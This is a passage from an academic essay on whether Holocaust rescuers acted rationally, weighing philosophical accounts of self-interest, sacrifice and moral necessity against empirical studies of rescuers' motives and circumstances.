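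So someone who learned to care about strangers in the 1920s may have served her own good, even if it later led her into great danger. But when a fugitive knocks on her door, the risk is no longer remote. Schmidtz admits that the self-regarding case may not justify falling on a grenade to save one's comrades. He answers that people who already have such commitments would be irrational not to act on them. This follows on the aim-based theory, which starts from her present concerns. On the self-interest theory, her earlier reasons for becoming kind do not settle what she should do now. If turning the fugitive away would be better for her over the rest of her life, that is the rational thing to do, even if becoming kind was good for her.

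Schmidtz also suggests that a loss is self-sacrifice only when someone deliberately gives up what she prefers more for what she prefers less. On this view, a rescuer who wanted above all to save the man would have sacrificed nothing, even if the police shot her.

### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, had already shown why preference is a bad guide to sacrifice. His target was the view, which Richard Brandt once held, that a person's interest is whatever he would most want to do, all things considered, if he had all the relevant information. The argument runs as follows:

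1. Suppose that an act is in a person's self-interest if it is what he most wants to do, all things considered, when fully informed.
2. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and contrary to the agent's self-interest.
3. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
4. If it is also informed, then by step 1 it is in his self-interest.
5. So no act can be voluntary, informed and contrary to the agent's self-interest, and self-sacrifice is impossible.

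Since people plainly can sacrifice themselves, Overvold concludes that the account of self-interest in step 1 must be wrong. One might object to step 3 because people sometimes act from duty and not from desire. Overvold replies that he, like Brandt, uses "want" to cover any motive, including the wish to do one's duty.

Overvold's example is a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and live happily. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty at times but gotten over it and had a long, satisfying life. The father knew all this and still preferred to die. On the theory in step 1, dying was therefore in his best interest, which seems absurd. Brandt came to agree that people must have some desires whose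 satisfaction is not in their interest.

One repair is to limit a person's interest to pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The father then clearly gave up a great deal. But Overvold thought this view no more plausible than hedonism in general, since knowledge and achievement also seem to make people's lives better.

He preferred to count towards a person's interest only desires for things that could not happen unless that person existed at the time. The man in the cellar could survive whether or not the rescuer existed, so her desire for his survival does not count. Her desire to go on living does count, and so does a desire not to be someone who turns people away. This usefully separates the concern for others that Badhwar finds in rescuers from their concern with who they are, since only the latter can make rescue good for the rescuer.

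Heathwood objects that this restriction excludes desires for the success of one's children or one's team, even though satisfying those desires seems to make one's life go better. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, also found the restriction counterintuitive and rejected the desire theory altogether.

Heathwood keeps the desire theory and counts every desire, including those for other people's good. He compares possible lives by how well each would satisfy the desires the person would have during it, not by which life the person prefers at the moment of choice. The father preferred the shorter life, but the longer one would have satisfied many more of his desires. Likewise, a couple who would rather die than turn the man away can still be worse off if the police kill them, because they will never have the desires they would have formed and satisfied over another forty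 years.

It is harder to say whether a rescuer who was never caught made a sacrifice. Heathwood discusses Alice, who spends a Friday evening volunteering at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. If she would have spent the evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, and would hardly have enjoyed the dancing, it is no longer obvious that volunteering left her worse off. The same may be true of a rescuer who could not have enjoyed a quiet evening at home because he would have kept thinking about the man, at least as long as nobody finds the man.

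These repairs make self-sacrifice possible again, but they also bring back the original difficulty. If a rescuer's interest includes everything she most wants, her rescue is rational under the self-interest theory, but only because that theory has become the same as the aim-based theory. If her interest includes less, she can knowingly act against it, and whenever she does, she is irrational under the self-interest theory.

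### Foot's Letter-Writers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot first argued that the virtues always benefit their possessors, but by 1978 she thought that justice and charity might benefit only other people, since they could require extreme sacrifice. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she suggested that the apparent sacrifice might not be a real one.

Foot's example was a partly invented group she called the Letter-Writers, based on letters by people whom the Nazis had condemned to death for opposing them. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Lott (2018) explains that Foot imagines them free to go home to their families if they gave up their resistance. In one sense they sacrificed their happiness by refusing, because they longed to go home and there was nothing wrong with wanting to. In another sense they did not, because they could go home only by going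 along with the Nazis, and they did not see what they would have gained that way as their happiness, which "they might have said, was not something possible for them."

Foot needed a sense of "happiness" that excludes what people get by doing wrong. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve, she argued for this sense using the case of Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children. She said that someone who had made it possible for the Wests to go on enjoying their crimes would surely not have benefited them. If benefiting people means doing something for their good, then their good cannot include evil pleasures. Foot suggested that happiness, in this sense, is the enjoyment of good things.

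Not everyone will share Foot's intuition about the Wests, since we might refuse to say they benefited simply because we do not want such people to have what they want. But her claim about the Letter-Writers is easier to accept than McDowell's, because she doesn't deny that they lost something, only that they could have kept it by giving in. Lott imagines someone who refuses to cooperate with an evil regime and spends years in solitary confinement. Lott accepts that the choice is heroic, but thinks the prisoner's life goes worse because she can no longer talk to friends or do most of the things that make up a good human life.

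Foot's point does not easily apply to rescuers. The Letter-Writers could have lived only by collaborating with evil, as could the farm boy in one of her later papers, who chose death over joining the SS. But a couple who turn a fugitive away may be doing nothing unjust. If hiding him is their duty, Foot could say that they cannot keep their happiness by turning him away. If it goes beyond duty, as it may have in occupied Poland, they can refuse and still have a happy life in her sense, so hiding him does put that life at risk.

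Even when neither option offers the agent happiness, one may still be better for him than the other. If the Letter-Writer had given in, he would have lived with a bad conscience, but he would have seen his children grow up. A self-interest theorist can grant that this would not be happiness and still think it better for him than execution.

### Sidgwick's dualism

Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, argues that what people morally ought to do almost always conflicts with what they ought to do out of self-interest. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought such conflicts were less common but could not find a way to rule them out. In the chapter "Happiness and Duty" of *The Methods of Ethics*, he considers punishment, reputation and conscience, and concludes that doing one's duty is usually, but not always, in one's own interest.

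Sidgwick saw this as a problem about reason itself, because two principles seemed to him equally rational. The first was that each person should seek her own greatest happiness. He thought the distinction between persons was real and fundamental, so it would matter to the couple in a special way that the lives at risk were their own. The second was that each person should count everyone's happiness equally, since no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

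With the couple's original numbers, the two principles conflict. Hiding the man saves slightly more lives on average than it loses, so if all three lives count equally, they should hide him. If each of them considers only his or her own happiness, and guilt would not make them unhappy enough to change the result, they should turn him away. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, they should turn him away under both principles.

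Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. A God who rewarded dutiful people after death would remove it, but he did not think ethics could show that such a God existed. Without a guarantee of this kind, he concluded, reason could not settle what to do when duty and self-interest conflicted, and people would have to follow whichever non-rational impulse was stronger.

One could take this to mean that hiding the man and turning him away are both rationally permissible, in which case the rescuer would not be irrational. Sidgwick saw it as a contradiction, because each principle is meant to determine what the couple ought to do, and they will violate one of them whatever they choose. Even on the first reading, the dualism provides no way to weigh a small loss to oneself against a great loss to someone else. A man who let a fugitive be caught to avoid losing a day's wages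 would still be following one of Sidgwick's two principles.

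## What studies of rescuers found about motives, costs and choice

Under the aim-based theory, whether a rescuer was rational depends on how much she cared about the person she hid. Badhwar's argument depends on how rescuers saw themselves. Since the 1980s, psychologists and social scientists have interviewed hundreds of rescuers about questions like these, usually decades after the war. They disagree about whether character or circumstances mattered more and whether rescuers weighed costs at all.

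### The altruistic personality

The best-known study is *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) by the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner. Samuel Oliner was a survivor, and *The Psychology of Altruism*, a review of the book in First Things, mentions a peasant woman named Balwina whose kindness he remembered. The Oliners reported interviewing 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers and 150 survivors. Later researchers have used a data file with slightly different groups. Kroneberg (2011), in *Die Erklärung sozialen Handelns* (The Explanation of Social Action), counts 346 rescuers and a comparison group of 164 people of similar sex, education and wartime location.

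The Oliners found that rescuers tended to have had warmer relations with their parents and more friends from other classes and religions. Rescuers also felt more empathy and a stronger sense of responsibility for people outside their own circle. The Oliners combined such traits into a measure they called "extensivity", which correctly sorted 73.1 per cent of their sample into rescuers and non-rescuers. Guessing "rescuer" every time would have done nearly as well in Kroneberg's version of the data, where about 68 per cent of the people were rescuers.

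Facing History's *Understanding Rescue* quotes the Oliners as writing that rescuers' participation "was not determined by circumstances but by their own personal qualities". This claim goes further than their evidence, and they said themselves that the traits were neither necessary nor sufficient for rescue. The rescuers and the comparison group also overlapped, since 67 people in the comparison group said they had done something out of the ordinary during the war to help others or resist the Nazis, and 45 of them had helped someone directly.

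The larger problem is how the Oliners found their rescuers. Yad Vashem had honoured 95 per cent of them, and because it selects for humanitarian motives, they would look altruistic even if most helpers were not. The Oliners could also interview only people who were still alive in the 1980s and had a known address, which excluded anyone the Germans had executed for helping.

Nechama Tec's 1986 study of Poland has a related difficulty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rescuers, Holocaust*, Tec considered more than 300 Jews who survived outside the ghettos and camps and found that over 80 per cent had received altruistic help. But if paid helpers were more likely to abandon people when the money ran out, fewer of the people they sheltered would have survived to be included in the study.

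Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, avoided one of these problems by looking for rescuers whom nobody had honoured or interviewed. Survivors named 115 people, 80 of whom took part in 1991. The researchers compared them with 73 bystanders, many of whom had lived next door to a rescuer, and with 43 people who had left Europe before the war and never faced the choice. To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewers said they were studying the activities and well-being of older immigrants, and they did not mention the war until after the personality questions.

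The rescuers scored higher than the bystanders on all seven traits that Midlarsky and colleagues measured, including empathy, willingness to take risks and a sense of social responsibility. From these scores alone, the researchers could correctly sort 93 per cent of the participants into rescuers and others. They could hardly tell the bystanders from the emigrants, though the bystanders scored lower on risk-taking and social responsibility. This suggests that the rescuers were unusual and most bystanders were fairly ordinary people.

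Still, the researchers measured these traits almost fifty years after the events. Someone who hid a family for two years may have come to think of herself as brave and responsible because she did it. The comparison with emigrants doesn't help rule this out, because if rescuing had changed the rescuers, they would differ from both of the other groups in the way the researchers found.

### Monroe's case against rational choice

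In a 1990 article in *Ethics*, the political scientist Kristen Monroe, with Michael Barton and Ute Klingemann, drew on long interviews with rescuers to argue that rational choice theory cannot explain rescue. Monroe's wider project also covered other people who had risked their lives for someone, as well as philanthropists and entrepreneurs. The rescuers denied having weighed costs against benefits, and many found the suggestion senseless. Monroe concluded that they saw themselves as part of a single humanity, and that this sense of who they were left them with no alternative to consider. On this view, danger affected how carefully they helped, but not whether they helped.

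Monroe's *The Hand of Compassion* develops the argument through portraits of individual rescuers. One is Irene, the Polish woman whose later satisfaction Badhwar quotes. She hid eighteen Jews in the house of the German major who employed her as his housekeeper. Monroe later reported that identity also took precedence over choice among the bystanders and Nazis she interviewed. If she is right, all three groups acted from identity, and rescuers differed from Nazis in what their identities were. Their shared feeling of having no choice therefore cannot show that one identity was better than another.

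Monroe's account also bears on a dispute about whom rescuers thought they were helping. The philosopher Richard Rorty had suggested that people were more likely to help a Jewish neighbour as a fellow Dane or a fellow parent than as a fellow human being, because solidarity needs a group smaller than humanity. As Kroneberg recounts, Norman Geras replied that rescuers usually said they had helped because the person was a human being in trouble. Both motives appear in the psychologist Eva Fogelman's interviews with 300 rescuers and more than 150 of the people they saved. In *The Rescuer Self*, she sorted the rescuers by their first motive. The largest group had moral motives, and the second largest were attached to particular Jews or to the Jewish people. Others acted from political conviction or professional duty, or were children helping their parents.

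Monroe's evidence is weaker on how rescuers decided than on what they valued. In an exchange reprinted by Kroneberg, a rescuer named Margot says she never considered other options or the danger to her family. She compares her situation to seeing someone fall into the water, where anyone who stopped to ask whether to help would be too late. But the interviewer had asked whether her decision was totally spontaneous and came from her feelings, and Kroneberg calls the questions leading. People may also be bad at noticing how they decide, and after forty years Margot might remember feeling certain but have forgotten a brief doubt.

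Kroneberg gives some reasons to trust such memories. People remember unusual and emotional events better than routine ones, and leaving out respondents whose recall the Oliners' interviewers thought was poor did not change Kroneberg's results much. These are better reasons to trust memories of whether a request or a search happened than memories of what someone was thinking at the time.

In the Oliners' data, thirty-eight people who had given direct help also said they had refused to help somebody on another occasion. This is awkward for Monroe's account, because their identities had presumably not changed in between, so something about the situation must have made the difference.

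### Opp's reply

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp defended a rational actor account against Monroe in 1997. He accepted that narrow versions, in which selfish people respond to money and punishment, could not explain unpaid rescue. In his broader version, people act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. They can also value things other than safety, such as defying the Nazis, keeping the respect of friends, or living up to a norm they have made their own.

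Klingemann and a co-author found that 70 per cent of the rescuers they interviewed said they had decided within minutes, mostly without consulting anyone. To explain this speed, Opp suggested that when a family in danger is standing at the door, the consequences of sending them away are so vivid that they crowd out thoughts about the risk.

People recalled the highest level of risk for roughly 136 decisions in the Oliners' file, and only 26 of these were refusals. This counts against the suggestion that rescuers helped because they thought it was safe, unless they exaggerated the danger in hindsight.

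The rest of Opp's account is harder to test. If fidelity to one's identity counts as an incentive, and vivid incentives can make people ignore others, then Opp can explain almost any decision after the fact. Sen found the same difficulty in revealed preference. But Opp pointed out a similar gap in Monroe's theory, which does not predict what people will do when parts of their identity conflict. A mother might feel that she has to protect both the stranger and her children. To make progress, researchers had to measure people's circumstances separately and see whether they made a difference.

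### Being asked

In *The importance of being asked* (2000), the sociologists Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' interviews and found that a direct request made a person much more likely to help. Of the several other signs of opportunity and danger they tested, only the number of rooms in the person's home had a clear effect.

Kroneberg later corrected a flaw in this analysis. Varese and Yaish had counted people who only took part in resistance as rescuers, then used resistance membership to predict who was a rescuer. This produced the absurd estimate that members' odds of helping were 87,378 times those of non-members. Kroneberg separated rescuers from resistance-only participants and treated each decision as a case, so someone who had helped one person and refused another appeared twice. People helped in 246 of 302 cases (81 per cent) when asked, and in 115 of 203 (57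 per cent) when not asked. The odds of helping were therefore about 3.4 times as high after a request.

It also mattered who did the asking. Kroneberg could identify this in 239 cases:

| Who asked | Cases | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|
| The person in need | 55 | 82% |
| A relative | 29 | 93% |
| A friend | 34 | 91% |
| A priest, pastor, nun or doctor | 13 | 100% |
| A resistance group | 23 | 91% |
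| An acquaintance | 58 | 79% |
| A stranger | 27 | 78% |

In more than three-quarters of these cases, the request came through someone other than the person in danger. In a working paper, *Altruism*, Varese and Yaish explain that someone willing to hide a Jew might not know anyone who needed hiding, and that a stranger who asked for help might be an informer. A friend or a priest could introduce the two and vouch for the person in danger.

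Varese and Yaish also found that few people refused when asked, and inferred that rescuers had already shown others that they were willing to help. This may well be true, but the low number of refusals probably has more to do with the sample, which consisted mostly of rescuers. Even the highest estimate that Kroneberg cites puts rescuers at a quarter of one per cent of the population under Nazi rule. Kroneberg counts 56 refusals, 38 of them by people who had helped someone else. The other 18 came from the 119 people who gave no direct help, or about 15 per cent of that group. These people were not randomly sampled either, so the percentage is only a rough guide. But if even 1.5 per cent of non-helpers across occupied Europe had turned someone away, those who refused would have outnumbered the rescuers six to one.

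The odds ratio is more reliable than the percentages because it does not depend on how many rescuers the Oliners chose to interview. But it would be too high if people who had never helped anyone forgot, or preferred not to mention, requests they had refused.

Requests for help could have worked in more than one way. *Resolute Heroes* (Varese and Yaish, 2005) begins with Jean Kowalyk, a seamstress in a Ukrainian village who had watched the Germans mistreat forced labourers day after day. A Jewish doctor her family knew came to her door, knelt, put his arms around her legs and begged for help. She hid him and several others behind a false wall until the end of the war. Varese and Yaish prefer the explanation that she had long wanted to help and the doctor gave her the chance. Jon Elster suggested that a request like this can instead create a willingness that was not there before.

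Varese and Yaish tried to decide between the two explanations by testing whether requests had more effect on people with a strong sense of responsibility for others. They found that requests did affect these people more, as one would expect if requests gave willing people an opportunity to help. When Kroneberg repeated the test, controlling for more factors, this difference almost disappeared, so the question remains open.

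If requests for help worked mainly by giving people an opportunity to help, a neighbour's inaction doesn't show that he cared little about the people in danger. He may never have been asked, and he may not have known how to find anyone who needed hiding. That would excuse some bystanders, but not those who were certain of what was happening and took care not to be asked.

### Rooms, money and churches

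Other researchers also found that rescue varied with people's circumstances. Gross (1994), in *Jewish Rescue in Holland and France During the Second World War*, surveyed 174 rescuers, mostly from places such as Le Chambon where whole communities had organised to help. Supportive networks and material help explained differences among these rescuers better than personal motives did. The results show what allowed people to do more once they had started, but may not show what led them to start, because Gross had no comparison group of people who never helped.

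Hoffman (2011), in *Does Higher Income Make You More Altruistic?*, found more rescuers in richer countries than in poorer ones, and that richer people within a country were more likely to have been rescuers. The effect of individual income remained after Hoffman allowed for the number of rooms in people's homes and other things that made rescue easier, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rescuing Jews is a normal good* (2011). Hoffman interprets this to mean that people become more altruistic as their income rises, since the rich might seem to have had more to lose.

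The comparison between countries is hard to interpret because penalties for helping were generally milder in the richer western countries. The evidence about individuals is better, but income may reflect hard-to-measure advantages such as useful contacts or the confidence to deal with officials. In Kroneberg's analyses, money usually made help more likely, but the effect was modest and often too uncertain to rule out chance.

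Braun's *Protectors of Pluralism* compares communities rather than individuals. Almelo and Borne were neighbouring Dutch textile towns with similar populations and the same occupiers. In Almelo, two Catholic chaplains hid Jews in a church and then placed them with trusted parishioners, and 42 per cent of the town's Jews survived. Borne had three Catholic congregations but no successful Catholic rescue network, and 22 per cent of its Jews escaped deportation.

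Braun argues that churches were more likely to protect Jews where church members were a local minority. Members of a small, close-knit congregation could organise in secret with less fear of betrayal, and their leaders could more easily imagine being persecuted themselves. Braun used German records on 123,000 Dutch and 52,000 Belgian Jews to test whether those who lived near minority churches were more likely to evade deportation. Unlike interviews, these records include people who died, but they don't show what any particular parishioner was thinking. For that, Braun relies partly on post-war testimony, which over-represents survivors and reflects what people later wanted to commemorate.

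Neither Gross nor Braun shows that motives were unimportant. A network could make hiding someone less dangerous, but somebody still had to want to do it. Braun's own explanation includes minority leaders' greater sympathy for Jews.

### Sudden rescues and long ones

The best evidence that heroes act without deliberating comes from emergencies. In 2014 the psychologists David Rand and Ziv Epstein studied recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, an American and Canadian award for risking one's life to save someone else. They collected interviews in which 51 recipients described their decisions, and asked other people to rate how intuitive or deliberate each decision sounded. The raters judged most of the decisions to be highly intuitive, even when the rescuer would have had time to think.

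The raters, however, judged how people talked about their decisions after receiving a medal. Someone who hesitated before entering a burning car might not want to tell a journalist about it. People who thought about the danger and did not attempt a rescue received no medal, so they were not among those interviewed.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to hiding someone, which takes much longer than the few minutes of a river rescue. Fogelman found that many rescuers began with little deliberation, usually because a friend or acquaintance asked, and then followed what she calls an "upward curve of risk". They might smuggle food into a ghetto, later bring somebody out, and end up sheltering that person for years. Few could have known at the start how long it would last, so they may never have decided at one moment to accept the whole danger, but they had many chances to stop.

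Rescuers also had to plan. Miep Gies, who bought food for the people hiding above Otto Frank's offices in Amsterdam, spread her shopping across several stores to avoid suspicion. Some rescuers began planning before they had anyone to help. Paulsson's *The Rescue of Jews by Non-Jews* describes a Warsaw couple named Broniak who lived near the railway line to Treblinka and saw the trains pass. Mr Broniak built a hiding place in their flat although he didn't know any Jews. He then went to a station where a Jewish work gang was employed, made friends with one of the men and offered him the shelter. The man survived there until the area was liberated in 1944. Paulsson says most cases were less straightforward.

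Fogelman writes that rescuers thought about the person in trouble and not about the danger to themselves, but also that they offered help only when they believed it had a good chance of working. These claims are compatible if people can judge quickly whether help is likely to work without comparing all the risks and benefits.

Kroneberg's results are consistent with this. When nobody had asked for help, people in the resistance were much more likely than others to help, and people with more rooms in their homes were somewhat more likely to. After a request, neither factor made a noticeable difference. Kroneberg argues that a request often prompted people to help straight away, while people who had to take the first step weighed up their situation. Another possible explanation is that fugitives and go-betweens chose to ask people already in a good position to help. Kroneberg doubts that this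 accounts for the whole pattern, but nobody can now collect new data to check.

### Quick decisions and good reasons

If Monroe is right that many rescuers calculated nothing, then people do not always consciously compare costs and benefits before acting. Most rational choice theorists do not believe that they do. The finding would not show that the rescuers lacked good reasons, because a fact can count in favour of an act even when the agent does not explicitly reason from it. If the doctor at Kowalyk's door would have died without her help, that was a reason to let him in, however long she thought about it. This does not settle what rescuers meant when they said they had no choice.

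A better test of whether a quick decision was responsive to reasons is whether the person would have decided differently in other circumstances. If Kowalyk had known that German soldiers were searching the house that night, she might have told the doctor to hide in the woods and come back later. The 38 people who helped once and refused once may have been responding to such differences, or they may just have been more frightened the second time.

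Evidence that circumstances mattered does not show that rescuers acted out of self-interest, even if people helped more when they had spare rooms or less when they saw more danger. In the invented example of the couple and the fugitive, a couple who gave the man's life a weight of 0.5 would hide him when the chance of discovery was 0.1 and turn him away when it was 0.2. They respond to the danger because they care about him as well as about themselves. A couple who gave his life no weight would refuse at either level of danger.

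By this reasoning, someone completely undeterred by danger must either care enormously about the fugitive or not be weighing the danger. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010), in *Norms and Rationality in Electoral Participation and in the Rescue of Jews*, found that people with strong feelings of social responsibility tended to disregard the risks of helping. Kroneberg later found that, among people who had been asked for help, perceived risk strongly deterred those who felt little responsibility for others but had almost no effect on those who felt the most. The risk data are incomplete because the Oliners never asked people who had neither helped nor refused how dangerous helping would have been, so Kroneberg had to estimate the missing values statistically.

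Even if the result is sound, it concerns only danger to the helper and the helper's family. The Oliners' interviewers asked people how much risk they thought they had taken and how much they had imposed on their families. We cannot tell from the answers whether the same people would have ignored a danger to the person they were hiding.

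## Rescuers who say they had no choice

In 1944 the US War Refugee Board recruited Raoul Wallenberg, a Swedish businessman, to go to Budapest as a Swedish diplomat. He issued protective passports to Jews and set up "Swedish Houses" where they could shelter. When Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, began using trains, Wallenberg climbed up to the carriages and passed papers to the people inside. A friend asked him to pay more attention to his own safety. *Saints, Heroes and Moral Necessity* (Archer, 2015) quotes his reply that it was frightening at times, "but I have no choice". He said he had taken this mission on himself and could never go back to Stockholm without knowing he had done everything he could to save as many Jews as possible. The Soviet army arrested him in January 1945 on suspicion of espionage, and he never returned home.

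In one sense, Wallenberg had a choice. Gideon Hausner, who prosecuted Eichmann, admired him because he "had the choice of remaining in secure, neutral Sweden" and went to Budapest anyway. Wallenberg also says in his reply that he took the mission on himself, which implies a choice. So "I have no choice" must mean something else, and whether it helps to show that he acted reasonably depends on what he meant by it.

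People say they have no choice when someone is pointing a gun at them, or when a phobia keeps them off an aeroplane. They also say it when they have considered their options and found only one they could accept. If something like a phobia made Wallenberg stay, that would explain his decision but not make it reasonable. The rest of his reply sounds more like a conclusion, because it mentions what staying was for. Some of the rescuers in the Oliners' study explained themselves in the same way. One recalled her husband telling her that people would die unless the couple helped, and said she "could not stand that thought".

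Kyle Fruh calls this the "Non-Optionality Claim" in *Moral Heroism without Virtue* (2025), and notes that organ donors and people who intervene in emergencies make it too. False modesty may explain the claim when someone is accepting a medal, but Wallenberg was answering a friend who wanted him to be careful, so he had no praise to deflect. Other philosophers read the claim as a statement of duty. Fruh prefers a third reading, from Bernard Williams.

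### "Must" and "ought"

Williams's essay *Practical Necessity* (1981) begins with the everyday experience of deliberating and concluding that one must do something. "Must" is stronger than "ought". Someone who concludes that she ought to do something has found the course that best fits her reasons, motives and circumstances. Williams wrote, in a line that Archer quotes, that "ought is related to must as best is related to only". For a woman who decides that she ought to let a fugitive in, sending him away is still an option, though a worse one, but if she decides that she must let him in, it is no longer an option for her.

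The two conclusions also differ in what would prove them wrong. If she deliberately sends him away, she was mistaken about herself in saying that she could not, but she may still have been right that she ought not to. Williams therefore took the "cannot" literally, as a report of an incapacity. He called it a moral incapacity when it expresses the person's moral outlook.

A moral incapacity differs from a phobia in its place in deliberation. Roman Altshuler explains in his chapter in Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013) that people take their physical and psychological limits as given when they deliberate, so a man who knows he will panic on an aeroplane plans to go by train. By contrast, a person discovers a moral incapacity by deliberating. Altshuler's example is a butler with an honest disposition who finds, when a constable asks whether his master is at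 home, that he has to say yes. Not every honest person would have found this, and he may not have known it about himself until he was asked. Likewise, a rescuer might not have known that she was unable to turn someone away until that person came to her door.

Williams thought such actions are more fully a person's own than most, because they express the loyalties, projects and other motivations that make up the person's character and shape their deliberation. This kind of necessity therefore does not excuse anyone as being held at gunpoint or having a phobia might.

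Many rescuers said they decided within minutes or never considered an alternative, which seems to count against a theory built on deliberation. The philosopher Craig Taylor raised a similar difficulty with the case of a revolutionary who decides he must shoot a traitor, aims, and finds he cannot pull the trigger because it would be wrong. All his deliberation had favoured shooting. Williams had already allowed, however, that it is enough if the person could have reached the same conclusion by deliberating from the dispositions he already had. This makes the theory fit quick rescues but also makes it harder to check, since nobody can observe reasoning that did not take place.

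Ton van den Beld suspected that there is no incapacity and that "I cannot" is an emphatic way of saying "I ought not and I shall not". Williams's favourite example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told the Diet of Worms in 1521, "Here I stand, I can do no other", although the words were added to the record later. Luther is also supposed to have said "God help me". Van den Beld pointed out that a man who really could not recant would not need help to hold out.

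Archer replies that rescuers interviewed decades later were hardly announcing what they intended to do. This is a fair point about the grammar of "I shall not", but they could still have been reporting a past resolve. Nobody tested whether they were able to refuse, and their helping is equally good evidence of an incapacity to refuse and of a firm decision to help. In the Oliners' data, thirty-eight people helped on one occasion and refused on another, so a general willingness to help did not always amount to an inability to refuse. Giving in under extreme pressure would be weaker evidence against such an inability. Altshuler cites Gary Watson's comparison with an agoraphobic who runs out of a burning house but still cannot leave home on an ordinary day. Similarly, someone who gave up a family under torture may have been unable to turn them away when they arrived.

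### Love and identity

Harry Frankfurt also thought that some actions are impossible for a person because of who he is, but he traced this to love. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt 2005) defines love as an involuntary concern for the good of something for its own sake, whether that is a person, a group or a moral ideal. People cannot stop loving by deciding to, and while they love something they cannot help treating its needs as reasons to act. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. It differs from the compulsion of an addict who submits to a craving he hates and regards as alien, because the lover wholeheartedly endorses the necessity and would not try to be rid of it.

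Such a necessity can override a person's own judgement. Frankfurt describes someone who thinks an act appropriate, or even mandatory, but finds when the time comes that he cannot go through with it. For example, a householder who believed that the law obliged him to hand over a child might find on the way to the police station that he could not do it.

Frankfurt used the idea against Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agreed that the preference involves no error of logic but said that anyone who had it would be crazy. He called this defect of the will "volitional irrationality". Even having to weigh the two options would mean that something was wrong with a person. Risking death does not by itself mean that a rescuer has this defect. Frankfurt thought the love of life was universal and that loving death for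 its own sake would make no sense, but he allowed that a sensible person can accept death for something he cares about more.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, gave reflection a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). On her view, people can always step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by consulting their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, doctor or Christian. Each identity rules out some actions, and an obligation forbids whatever would destroy an identity they cannot give up. Wallenberg's remark about going back to Stockholm fits this account well, since he could have made the journey only by ceasing to be the man he took himself to be.

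Korsgaard then argued that all our other identities depend on our identity as human beings. People need reasons to act, and they get those reasons from identities that they, as reflective human beings, have endorsed. So anyone who acts is committed to valuing the source of those reasons. She concluded, in a sentence reprinted by Philosophy News, that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

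Of the three, only Korsgaard makes the necessity fully a matter of reason. She holds that anyone who reflected far enough would have to accept certain demands, whatever they cared about. Williams gave reasoning a smaller part. He thought sound deliberation reaches the "must" from motivations the person already has, so someone with different motivations could reason just as well and reach a different "must". Frankfurt held that love "is not a conclusion" and that practical reason derives its authority from love. He also thought that rationalists misdescribe moral failure, since we respond differently to sinners and fools.

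### Whether a rescuer without alternatives makes a sacrifice

If rescuers really could not do otherwise, perhaps they gave nothing up, and the worry that they paid too much would disappear. Archer argues for the first part of this. His target is the common view that going beyond duty always involves sacrifice, which explains why such acts are optional. Giving away half one's salary is optional, on this view, because it costs so much. His argument can be set out in steps:

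1. An act is a sacrifice only if the agent could have done something else that would have been better for her.
2. Acts that she is physically or psychologically incapable of do not count as things she could have done.
3. A moral incapacity differs from a psychological one only because the agent endorses it, and endorsing an incapacity cannot make an act available.
4. So acts that she is morally incapable of do not count either.
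5. Wallenberg and many other rescuers were morally incapable of refusing to help.
6. So their rescues were not sacrifices.

The first step is about alternatives because a person can lose something without making a sacrifice. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger to avoid a beating is worse off than before, but he has only avoided a greater loss. A prize-winner who gives part of the money to charity ends up richer and has still made a sacrifice. For the second step, Archer gives the example of Beethoven, who was completely deaf by the time he composed his Ninth Symphony. Hearing it might have made his life better, but he sacrificed nothing by not hearing it.

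Even if all six steps are right, the danger is unchanged. In the invented example, a couple who cannot bring themselves to refuse the fugitive face the same 0.2 chance of being killed by the police as a couple who could have refused but took the fugitive in. Any children in the house are also in the same danger either way. Archer's conclusion is compatible with this, since Beethoven's deafness was a terrible loss even though it was not a sacrifice. But the conclusion then does very little to resolve the original puzzle, which was about the risk.

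Rescuers' claim that they had no choice also doesn't show that they acted reasonably. Under the self-interest theory, an act is reasonable if it is the best of the person's options, so if rescue was the only option, it was the best by default. But staying would also be the best option for a gambler who was incapable of leaving the table, so this argument doesn't show that rescue was sensible.

The third step is also open to doubt. On Williams's account, the two kinds of incapacity differ in more than endorsement, because people take a psychological incapacity as given but reach a moral one by deliberating. Wallenberg had to consider going home to conclude that it was out of the question, and he would not have needed to rule it out if it had been as impossible as hearing was for Beethoven. He was instead unable to treat his own safety as a good enough reason to go. Archer could answer with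 Taylor's revolutionary, who discovers an incapacity he did not reach by deliberating. But Archer leaves that dispute open, and the third step is secure only if Taylor is right.

The argument also has an odd result when two people do the same thing. Suppose the police shoot two neighbours, each for hiding a man. One could never have turned her man away, while the other very nearly did. On Archer's view only the second made a sacrifice, although both lost the rest of their lives for the same cause. It seems better to say that the first woman made a sacrifice but did not experience it as one. Likewise, none of the people whom the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed about lifelong moral commitments saw their choices as an exercise in self-sacrifice.

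### Habit, praise and Arthur Caballero

If heroes cannot do otherwise, it is also unclear why anyone should praise them. Doing good is not enough to earn praise, since nobody admires lightning that strikes down a gunman. Smyth (2018) takes up this problem in *Ich kann nicht anders* and accepts Archer's conclusion that heroism is not self-sacrifice. Smyth asks only whether heroes' claims that they had no choice could be true, and doesn't treat those claims as proof.

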